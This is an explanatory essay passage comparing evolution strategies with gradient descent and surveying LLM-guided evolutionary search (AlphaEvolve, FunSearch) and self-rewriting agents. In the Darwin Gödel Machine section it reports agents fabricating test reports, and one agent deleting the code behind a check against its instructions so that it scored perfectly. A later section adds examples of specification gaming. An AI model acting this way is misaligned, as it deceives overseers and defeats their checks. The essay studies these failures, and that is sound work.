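Here *σ* sets the size of the random changes. For example, suppose that a network has two weights, and its score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The true direction of improvement is then (3, −1), but the computer doesn't know this. It tries three copies with *σ* = 0.1 and measures how much each score differs from the original network's:

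| Noise | Change in score | Change in score × noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2) |
| (−2, 1) | −0.7 | (1.4, −0.7) |
| (1, −1) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Sum | | (1.9, −0.9) |

Dividing the sum by 3 × 0.1 gives (6.3, −3.0), which points within 7 degrees of the true direction. It is about twice as long, but a smaller step would correct that. The copy with the worst score contributed most because its score clearly indicated a direction to avoid.

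Three copies were enough because there were only two weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each step into a useful part along the true gradient and a useless part at right angles to it. On a straight slope with *d* weights, the useless part is about √((*d* − 1) / *n*) times as long as the useful part. By Pythagoras's theorem, the alignment between the step and the true gradient is therefore

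alignment ≈ √(*n* / (*n* + *d*))

An alignment of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With 1,000 copies, the alignment falls quickly as the network grows:

| Weights | Alignment | Angle from the true gradient | Sideways movement per unit forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 6° | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 45° | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 88.2° | 32 |
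| 1 billion | 0.001 | 89.94° | 1,000 |

For a billion weights, the alignment is √(1,000 / 1,000,001,000), or about 0.001. If both methods took a step of the same length up a straight slope, the evolution strategy would gain a thousandth as much as gradient descent. It would also use 1,000 evaluations instead of the equivalent of three, so it would need over 300,000 times as much computation for the same progress. Raising the alignment to 0.9 would take more than four billion copies.

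### A correction at every word

Gradient descent also had unusually good material to learn from. A language model in training reads a piece of text, gives a probability to every possible next word, and then receives the word that the author actually wrote. The penalty for each guess is

penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

If the model gave the right word a probability of 1/16, the penalty is 4 bits. If training raises that to 1/4, the penalty falls to 2 bits. A passage of 1,000 words supplies about 1,000 such corrections, and backpropagation turns them all into changes to the weights. (In practice, the units are often pieces of words.)

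Turing imagined a pupil who had to learn "Casabianca" by guessing, and whose only feedback was a blow for each wrong word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and no clues, the pupil would need about 25,000 guesses on average to find one word of the poem. During training, a language model receives the right word after a single guess.

An evolution strategy can train on the same text, but it adds the 1,000 penalties into one score for each copy. This discards most of the information about which guesses were wrong and which weights caused the errors.

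The text also comes from people who can already reason, calculate and explain. A model can better predict the next line of a worked sum if it can do the arithmetic, and the text of a repair manual if it has learned how the parts fit together. Evolution started without such examples, so the success of language models doesn't show that gradient descent could have produced general competence from the same starting point.

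### When there is only a final score

Evolution strategies are much more competitive when nobody can supply the right answer at each step. A player in a video game, for example, may have to make hundreds of moves before learning the final score. Developers usually handle such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high scores. Reinforcement learning normally uses gradient descent, but it has to estimate the gradient from random trials.

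Salimans and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies. Reinforcement learning adds randomness to every action, so the noise in a simple estimate of the gradient grows with the length of the game. An evolution strategy randomises the network's weights once and then plays the whole game, so the noise doesn't grow in this way. Copies of the network can also run on separate processors that exchange only their scores, because each processor can recreate the others' random changes from shared seeds.

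An evolution strategy running on 1,440 processors in parallel trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games, it needed three to ten times as much data as a standard reinforcement-learning method to match that method's final performance. It partly made up for this by using about a third as much computation for a given amount of data. After an hour of training, it beat the published results of a day's reinforcement learning on 23 games and did worse on 28.

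These networks were small by today's standards, and few researchers expected the method to work on language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model at a time. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

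| Model | Correct before tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning's settings for each model but used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run, so the comparison was not biased in evolution's favour. In most cases, the evolution strategy also matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with less than a fifth of the training evaluations.

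This is a good result, but Countdown is a narrow test. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that most of the study used a single dataset and did not properly examine whether continued tuning damages the model. Its main complaint is that models lose earlier abilities. The Countdown scores can't show whether this happens, because a model could get better at arithmetic puzzles while getting worse at something else.

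### Larger populations and cheaper noise

Producing and applying random noise takes a lot of computation. A layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, so each copy needs that many random numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that needs only 8,192. It generates a column and a row of 4,096 random numbers each, then multiplies them to make a pattern that covers the whole layer. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations.

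The average of many patterns is much less restricted than any single pattern. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reports that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a layer of this width, if the score changes roughly linearly nearby.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which then scored 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for reinforcement learning on the same hardware in the same time. They also tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 12 hours, using 32 processors. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on those from HMMT, another competition. They had no reinforcement-learning result for the larger model because that method needed too much memory.

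Later work further reduced the computation the method needs. EGGROLL tests each random pattern twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi replaced the pair with a single test. Across 14 tuning tasks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, their version did better than EGGROLL on 11 in the same time and was not significantly worse on any.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that two copies can be enough to improve a capable model. Researchers commonly rescale the scores in each round to a fixed spread. With two copies, this turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty. Without the rescaling, two copies improved models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics and on sorting questions by type. This suggests that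 some failures of small populations came from how researchers processed the scores, though Cho and Han don't claim that two copies are always enough.

### Why 30 copies can tune billions of weights

Thirty copies of a 7-billion-parameter model are enough to improve it, although by the alignment formula they should produce a nearly useless direction. Dailey and colleagues calculate that each step moves the model about 15,000 units sideways for every unit forward. The steps still help because most of the sideways movement does very little harm.

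Salimans and colleagues give a simple example of why the number of weights can be misleading. Suppose a formula multiplies an input *x* by a weight. If the same input is supplied twice, the formula becomes *a* × *x* + *b* × *x*, which has two weights, but only their sum matters. Raising *a* by 5 and lowering *b* by 5 leaves the output unchanged. A trained language model probably has a vast number of less obvious combinations like this, so a random change to its weights can be large without affecting many answers.

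Dailey and colleagues also found that the model kept improving during much of the training even though all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from, which is surprising for an evolutionary method. The computer can still use the differences between the copies to work out how to improve the weights. Suppose the model solves 400 puzzles and three altered copies solve 380, 370 and 360. The average copy solves 370, so the computer moves the model's weights towards the noise in the first copy and away from the noise in the third.

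The combined step can succeed where the copies fail because it is much shorter. With the settings used for the 7-billion-parameter model, it is about 11 times shorter than the random change to a single copy. Damage from moving sideways grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the step does about 120 times less of it. The step can still move about half as far forward as a typical copy, because the useful parts of the noise add up while the useless parts largely cancel. In the puzzle experiments, the gain per step rose with the number of copies up to about 30, then levelled off.

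Smaller random changes produced better copies but slower learning. The score counts whole puzzles, and a tiny change to the weights may make the model pass or fail a few of them almost by chance. Larger changes make real differences easier to detect, but if the changes are too large, the scores no longer show which direction improves the model.

A genetic algorithm that kept only improved candidates would have rejected all 30 copies and stopped. The useful part of each step is the part that follows the gradient, so these experiments support estimating gradients from scores more than they support searching by natural selection. Dailey and colleagues, however, see their results as the start of a new way of thinking about optimisation.

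The same explanation is also a reason to take the forgetting objection seriously. Dailey and colleagues used the model's score on the puzzles to judge whether sideways movement was harmless, but that movement could still damage abilities the puzzles don't test, such as translating a letter.

### Has anyone trained a language model from scratch this way?

Tuning starts with a model that gradient descent has already trained on an enormous amount of text. Such a model can solve some puzzles, so its altered copies get different scores. If its weights were random, every copy would probably fail every puzzle, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

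Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from random weights, scoring it on how well it predicted text. The model had six layers of 256 units and predicted one character at a time. They designed it to use only eight-bit whole numbers, partly to show that evolution strategies can train networks that don't suit backpropagation. They tried populations from two to 1,048,576, and the small ones did much worse.

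With the largest population, the model trained by the evolution strategy needed an average of 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better. A transformer of the same width and depth, trained by gradient descent, needed 3.58. But the evolution strategy used about 180 times as much processor time, and the transformer was trained with a basic form of gradient descent that usually works less well for transformers than the methods companies prefer.

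Neither model was close to holding a conversation. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that people can predict English text at about one bit per character. The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model from scratch, and that extra computation can sometimes make up for limited data. It doesn't show that the method could train a broadly capable model at a reasonable cost, and nobody appears to have done so as of the end of November 2026.

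### What trained systems can do in late 2026

Gradient descent has produced systems that can handle many unfamiliar tasks. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out what to do. Astra was tested with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model choose which notes to carry forward.

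The same model scored 99.9% with different software around it, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and compress its record of the game. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one shows what a model can do with a memory system that suits it.

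METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. On 20 November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

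The models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These systems already help build their successors. METR studied the AI company Anthropic from August to October and estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, but thought the figure very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants rather than letting them do research alone. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered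 most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

### Is this general intelligence?

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends partly on the standard. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which even a perfect score on puzzle games wouldn't show. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI emphasised Astra's 99.9% score on such games but reported no result for it on GDPval, a test based on economically valuable work.

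Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, has long argued that models trained to predict text don't understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, who wrote with Lenat about combining language models with Cyc, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against a strong version of Marcus's claim, but weaker evidence against LeCun's, because solving a puzzle on a screen requires little knowledge of how real objects behave.

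In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that current systems are impressive but much less capable in real work than METR's chart and similar forecasts suggest. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research, where the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He also argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them right or wrong.

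If general intelligence means broad competence, these systems clearly have a good deal of it. They still fall short of people at some work that requires judgement, and the evidence doesn't show how quickly that will change. Reinforcement learning has improved their mathematics and programming especially quickly because computers can check the answers. Choosing a promising research question is harder to train because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. An evolution strategy would have the same difficulty because it also has to score its candidates.

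## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

A genetic algorithm usually mutates programs at random, and most of these edits break the program or leave it no better. A language model trained on people's code can propose edits that a programmer might try. Since 2022, researchers have replaced random mutation with language models while keeping the rest of the evolutionary algorithm.

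### Five bugs in one step

Lehman, Jain and colleagues compared random mutation with mutation by a language model in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They took a small program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two, and introduced up to five bugs by misnaming four variables and changing the two to a three. They counted how often a single mutation fixed every bug. With five bugs, random mutation never succeeded in 100,000 tries, but a language model with only 300 million weights could fix all five at once.

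Random mutation must happen on each fix separately, by chance. A programmer who corrects one misnamed variable will usually check the others. The model had learned to make connected changes like this from edits that programmers had saved on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with short messages describing them. To get a mutation, the researchers gave the model a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and it predicted the edit.

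The test allowed only one step, while a genetic algorithm normally runs for many generations. The algorithm could fix the bugs one at a time if each fix raised the score, but a program with one misnamed variable may score no better than a program with four.

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that describe walking robots made of masses and springs. They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each niche, and divided height, width and mass into 12 ranges each to make 1,728 niches. Each run started from one hand-written program and tested 1,024,000 edits. Most of the starting programs led to walkers in nearly every niche, although the language model's training data contained no programs of this kind.

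The model still depended on its training on ordinary code. It produced more useful edits when the researchers described the robots through a typical Python interface, with one command for adding a joint and another for adding a muscle, than when they used bare lists of data. The search also improved greatly after they used gradient descent to train the model further on edits that had succeeded in earlier runs.

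### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In 2023 Google DeepMind applied the same idea to mathematics with a system called FunSearch. One of its programs constructed a cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, on an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each dimension. The set had 512 points, and the previous record was 496. FunSearch also found a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive.

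Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can handle much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can evolve | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
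| Effect of a stronger language model | No benefit | Better results |

Davis, who also evaluated Cyc, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve.

Before AlphaEvolve runs, a person supplies a program that scores candidates and a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change. The starting program must be complete, but its functions can be as simple as one line that returns a constant. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps, which Novikov and colleagues illustrate with a program that trains a network to classify images.

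1. **Choose programs.** AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
2. **Build a prompt.** The prompt contains these programs, their scores and instructions for editing. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%.
3. **Propose an edit.** Google's language model Gemini explains its idea and writes replacements for specific pieces of code. In the example, it enlarges the network and adds a penalty for large weights.
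4. **Score the child.** The computer runs the new program on easy tests first, and moves on to harder tests only if the results are promising.
5. **Store the result.** The child goes into the database with its score and can become a parent later.

The database combines MAP-Elites with "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately. This makes it harder for the descendants of one early success to take over, as they did in the Royal Road experiments. A prompt can contain several programs, so the model can also combine ideas from them, which serves as recombination without cutting programs at random places.

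People can add equations, research papers or advice to the prompt. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), later work on AlphaEvolve showed that such advice can significantly affect the result. But Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends keeping the added material below 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) because longer material makes the mutations worse.

### Savings in Google's data centres

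One of AlphaEvolve's first practical results was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of processing power while it still has free memory, or the reverse, and whatever remains is then useless. The evolved rule gives each suitable machine a score and prefers the highest:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

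| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 gigabytes | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 processors, 8 gigabytes | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 processors, 64 gigabytes | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The last machine does worst because the job would use half its processors but only an eighth of its memory. A few more jobs like this would leave it with a lot of free memory but no free processors.

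AlphaEvolve developed the new rule from the one Google was already using, and scored candidates in a simulator using records of past workloads. Google tested the best candidate on more recent workloads before introducing it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources compared with the old rule. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a reinforcement learning solution partly because engineers can read it.

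AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's training. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, or tables of numbers, which the software divides into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size of the blocks, using half of a set of real cases for the search and the other half to test the result. With this rule, the operation ran 23% faster on average than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation had taken about a twentieth of the training time.

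Other gains were smaller than they first appeared. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that removing them was safe. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices that needs 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64, and the one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice.

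Saving one multiplication matters because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, so the saving applies again at every level. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, there are six levels:

| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| School method | 64⁶ = 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 49⁶ = 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48⁶ = 12.2 billion |

This is 12% fewer than Strassen's method needs, but the count leaves out additions and the time a computer spends moving data, so the new method may not run any faster. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, though people couldn't apply them to blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in total. For some of those sizes, researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

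AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for lists of multiplications, rather than evolving the list directly. The starting版本 of the program already used gradient descent for this search. Fifteen successive mutations changed how the program chose its starting numbers, measured its error and added noise. Gradient descent both trained the language model that proposed the mutations and did the numerical search inside the evolved program.

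Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It also lowered the best known upper limit in a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These are real discoveries, but most refine an existing answer. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems and advised on how to express them for the computer.

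### Results in 2026

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a wider range of uses:

- **Electricity grids.** A neural network that plans the flow of power found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.
- **Genetics.** A program that corrects DNA sequencing data made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.
- **Databases.** Google's Spanner database reduced by 20% the ratio between the data it writes to storage and the data in the original request.
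- **Deliveries.** The company FM Logistic found routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous, already optimised ones, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year.

These figures come from the company that sells the system and its partners and customers, so they are weaker evidence than results other researchers can check. The mathematician Terence Tao describes its value more specifically. He uses such tools to look for counterexamples to a possible inequality before trying to prove it.

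Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release of AlphaEvolve to Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and it became generally available in July 2026. By then, other researchers had built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on something only Google has.

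### How much does evolution contribute?

A language model could also produce many solutions without evolution if the user asked it to improve the same starting program thousands of times and kept the best answer. Evolution has an advantage when a good solution requires many improvements, because it can keep each one and build on it. A capable model reduces this advantage because it can make several good changes at once.

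Novikov and colleagues compared their full method with repeatedly giving the model the starting program, using the same amount of computation. The full method did better on both matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres. On matrix multiplication, using only a small language model also made the results worse. Both the evolutionary loop and the strength of the model therefore contributed. But the system's own developers ran these tests on just two problems, and in both a computer can score every small improvement.

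*MLEvolve* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 22 machine-learning competitions. The full system did well enough to earn a medal in 18 of them (81.8%), but in only 15 (68.2%) when the researchers replaced its search with a standard one. Luck could explain much of that difference. Removing the system's memory of earlier attempts reduced the number of medals by the same amount. The standard search still built on earlier programs, so the comparison shows only that one search method beat another.

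In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning routes and finding equations. Models that did well without evolution usually did well with it, but some that started with similar scores ended with very different ones. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on similar solutions. Models that kept producing very different solutions did no better on average. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that already scored well.

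The rate of improvement explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as a model's initial ability did. This is partly true by definition, because a run's final score is the result of all its improvements. The study also can't show how much evolution adds to plain sampling, because it measured initial ability from the best of 12 answers, while each evolutionary run produced 300. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

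Other researchers have improved the loop by giving more of the work to the language model. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the model can write and run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. For a bin-packing rule, it might generate some items and examine where the rule wastes space. With all three language models tested, this system found better rules for packing and for scheduling factory work than an otherwise identical system that could not run experiments. Both systems used the same population and selection, so the gain came from what the model did between candidates.

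They also describe systems that remove the outer search and let a single agent decide what to try. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run programs and act on the results. If such systems do as well as evolutionary ones, many problems may not need a separate population.

But the strongest model doesn't have to propose every mutation. *SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave most of the work to a small model and used a much more capable one only at intervals. When progress stalled, the larger model proposed a strategy that no program in the population was using, and the small model produced variations of it. Across 176 tasks, this did at least as well as systems that used the large model throughout, and it cut model costs by up to 80%. Routine edits apparently need much less intelligence than finding a new approach.

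### Agents that rewrite themselves

The loop that AlphaEvolve uses to evolve programs for other purposes can also evolve the software around a language model. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, trace this idea to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This program would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would improve its performance. Such proofs are far too difficult for real software, so the machine remained theoretical.

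The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It begins with one programming agent and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. At each step, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examines records of tasks it failed and edits its own code to produce a child. If the child can still edit programs, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

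In 80 steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had better tools for viewing and editing files, and could produce several solutions and choose between them. The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive and built only on the latest agent, which suggests that keeping earlier agents that seemed worse was useful. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

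Agents also sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not. An agent would write text that looked like a test report, then treat it as a real result. The researchers tried to evolve this fault away, using a check that looked for special markers in the agent's records. In a case of specification gaming, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The check then found no false reports, but the agent could still make them.

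In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents improve themselves through a procedure that people designed. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, lets agents edit this procedure too, so they can change how they look for improvements. Yu and colleagues built a similar system with two agents. One edits a program for solving optimisation problems, and the other edits both agents' instructions.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
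|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program, and some of the prompts | The language model, scoring program and selection rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, test tasks, archive rules and procedure for improvement |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its procedure for improvement | The language model, test tasks and rule for choosing parents |
| Yu and colleagues' system | The optimisation program and both agents' instructions | The language model and the rule for choosing parents |

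Yu and colleagues include the testing procedure among the optimisation program's editable files. An agent that can edit those files could raise its score by making the test easier, unless something outside the files prevented it.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from June 2026, evolves its evaluators as well as its agents. A fixed test becomes useless once every agent passes it, while evolving evaluators could keep making the tests harder. But the evaluators have to be judged by some outside standard. If agents and evaluators were judged only against each other, they could converge on an easy test that every agent passed.

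### Growing intelligence or searching with it?

In these results, evolution seems to be searching with intelligence that gradient descent had already produced. The results could also mean that evolution has begun to grow intelligence, but less of the evidence supports that explanation.

In every system in the table, the language model's weights stay fixed during a run. Its broad competence, including its knowledge of programming, comes from earlier training. The model can still write programs and answer questions without the evolutionary loop, but if the model is removed, the loop goes back to random edits, which could not reliably solve exercises for beginners. The loop does improve results, however. In AlphaEvolve's tests, it found better solutions than repeated sampling from the model did, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled an agent's scores without changing its language model.

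AlphaEvolve also comes closer than earlier systems to passing Yampolskiy's test for evolved software, which requires evolving a nontrivial program without human help or an existing version to start from. It can evolve hundreds of lines from a starting program that does almost nothing. But people still choose the outline, write the scoring program and often give advice. The language model also gets help from the enormous amount of existing software it was trained on, which Yampolskiy's conditions don't address.

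Evolution could contribute more directly to intelligence if its results were used to train new models. Lehman and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained a language model on their evolved walkers, and it learned to design walkers for particular kinds of ground. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future versions of Gemini on AlphaEvolve's discoveries. In both cases, the model learns by gradient descent from examples that evolution produced.

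Making Gemini faster to train could also start a cycle in which each model helps to build the next. But if each round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say each round takes months. At three months each, 69 rounds would take about 17 years. Larger improvements would shorten this, but they may not keep coming at the same rate.

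### Why the loop needs an automatic scorer

Language models often make suggestions that sound reasonable but don't work. An evolutionary loop can tolerate this because it runs every suggestion and discards the failures. It therefore needs an automatic scorer that can run thousands of times. If a person spent ten minutes judging each of 5,000 candidates, the search would take about 21 working weeks. A million candidates, which is at the low end for FunSearch, would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

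Most of the successes are in mathematics and computing because a program can score candidates there automatically, for example by counting multiplications or timing an operation. Checking whether a new drug is safe requires a reliable simulation or a laboratory experiment. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to judge qualities such as simplicity, but they have not optimised it to rely on such judgements, and a model's judgement of an idea is much weaker evidence than a successful test.

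Even in mathematics, the scorer needs careful design. Computers usually store numbers approximately, so a method for multiplying matrices could appear correct when it was only very close. AlphaEvolve's scorer therefore rounds each number in the method to a whole or half number before checking the method. Peng and colleagues hid the text that programs printed during scoring, because a program could have used it to pass information about the secret test cases back to the agent.

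According to Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. The experts recognized many of the requirements only after examining what the search produced.

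## Can a fitness function say what we want?

Evolving a good operating system requires a fitness function that measures how good an operating system is, and that function may be as hard to write as the operating system. It has to check that files survive a power cut, that old printers still work and that one user can't read another's private documents. Features also interact, and thirty on/off settings have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A fitness function for intelligence looks even harder to write, because it would have to cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

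Natural selection produced human intelligence without a fitness function that measured it. Animals that left more offspring were favoured, and reasoning well sometimes helped them do so. An engineer could likewise build a world in which intelligence helps programs reproduce. But the search would then produce whatever does well in that world, as it produced parasites in Tierra, and that might not be what the engineer wanted.

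### Sorting, proving and advising

A common reply is that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Wei also uses the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, though anyone can quickly tell whether it works. The website example overstates how easy checking is, because a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

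Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Ideally, people agree on what a good solution is, and a computer can check many solutions at once within seconds. The score should also closely match quality and rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them.

Sorting a list meets all these conditions. A good method needs roughly 10,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers, while checking that they are in order takes 999. A complete check must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The checking program may not be much shorter than a simple sorting program, but its author doesn't need to know how to sort.

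A proof that a sorting program works covers every possible list, including the ones nobody tests. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so their proofs could be checked without an answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

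However, the computer can't check whether the statement in Lean means what the mathematicians intended, so Bloom read every statement that software had translated for the test. Without such checks, a system can prove the wrong thing. According to the mathematician Baez, an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of one Erdős problem by exploiting an error in its formal statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation of another case, in which Erdős had left a key condition out of the original question, making the problem much easier.

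Good advice is far harder to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. If each generation of diets needed a five-year trial, 100 generations would take 500 years. People would also have to agree on what to measure, since a diet that lengthens life may make it miserable. A quicker score, such as whether people like the advice when they hear it, would also reward flattery. A general intelligence would need to give advice as well as sort lists, so part of its score would have to come from a substitute for what people want.

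### An empty list, a distant move and a test for speed

When the score is only a substitute for what we want, a search may produce specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the score's designer did not intend. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories from more than 50 researchers who had evolved things on computers. They asked for surprising stories, so the collection can't show how often gaming happens, but they think the most common surprise probably comes from selecting for something other than what was intended.

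GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving altered versions of them. In one story, researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The fitness function counted how many tests a version passed, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

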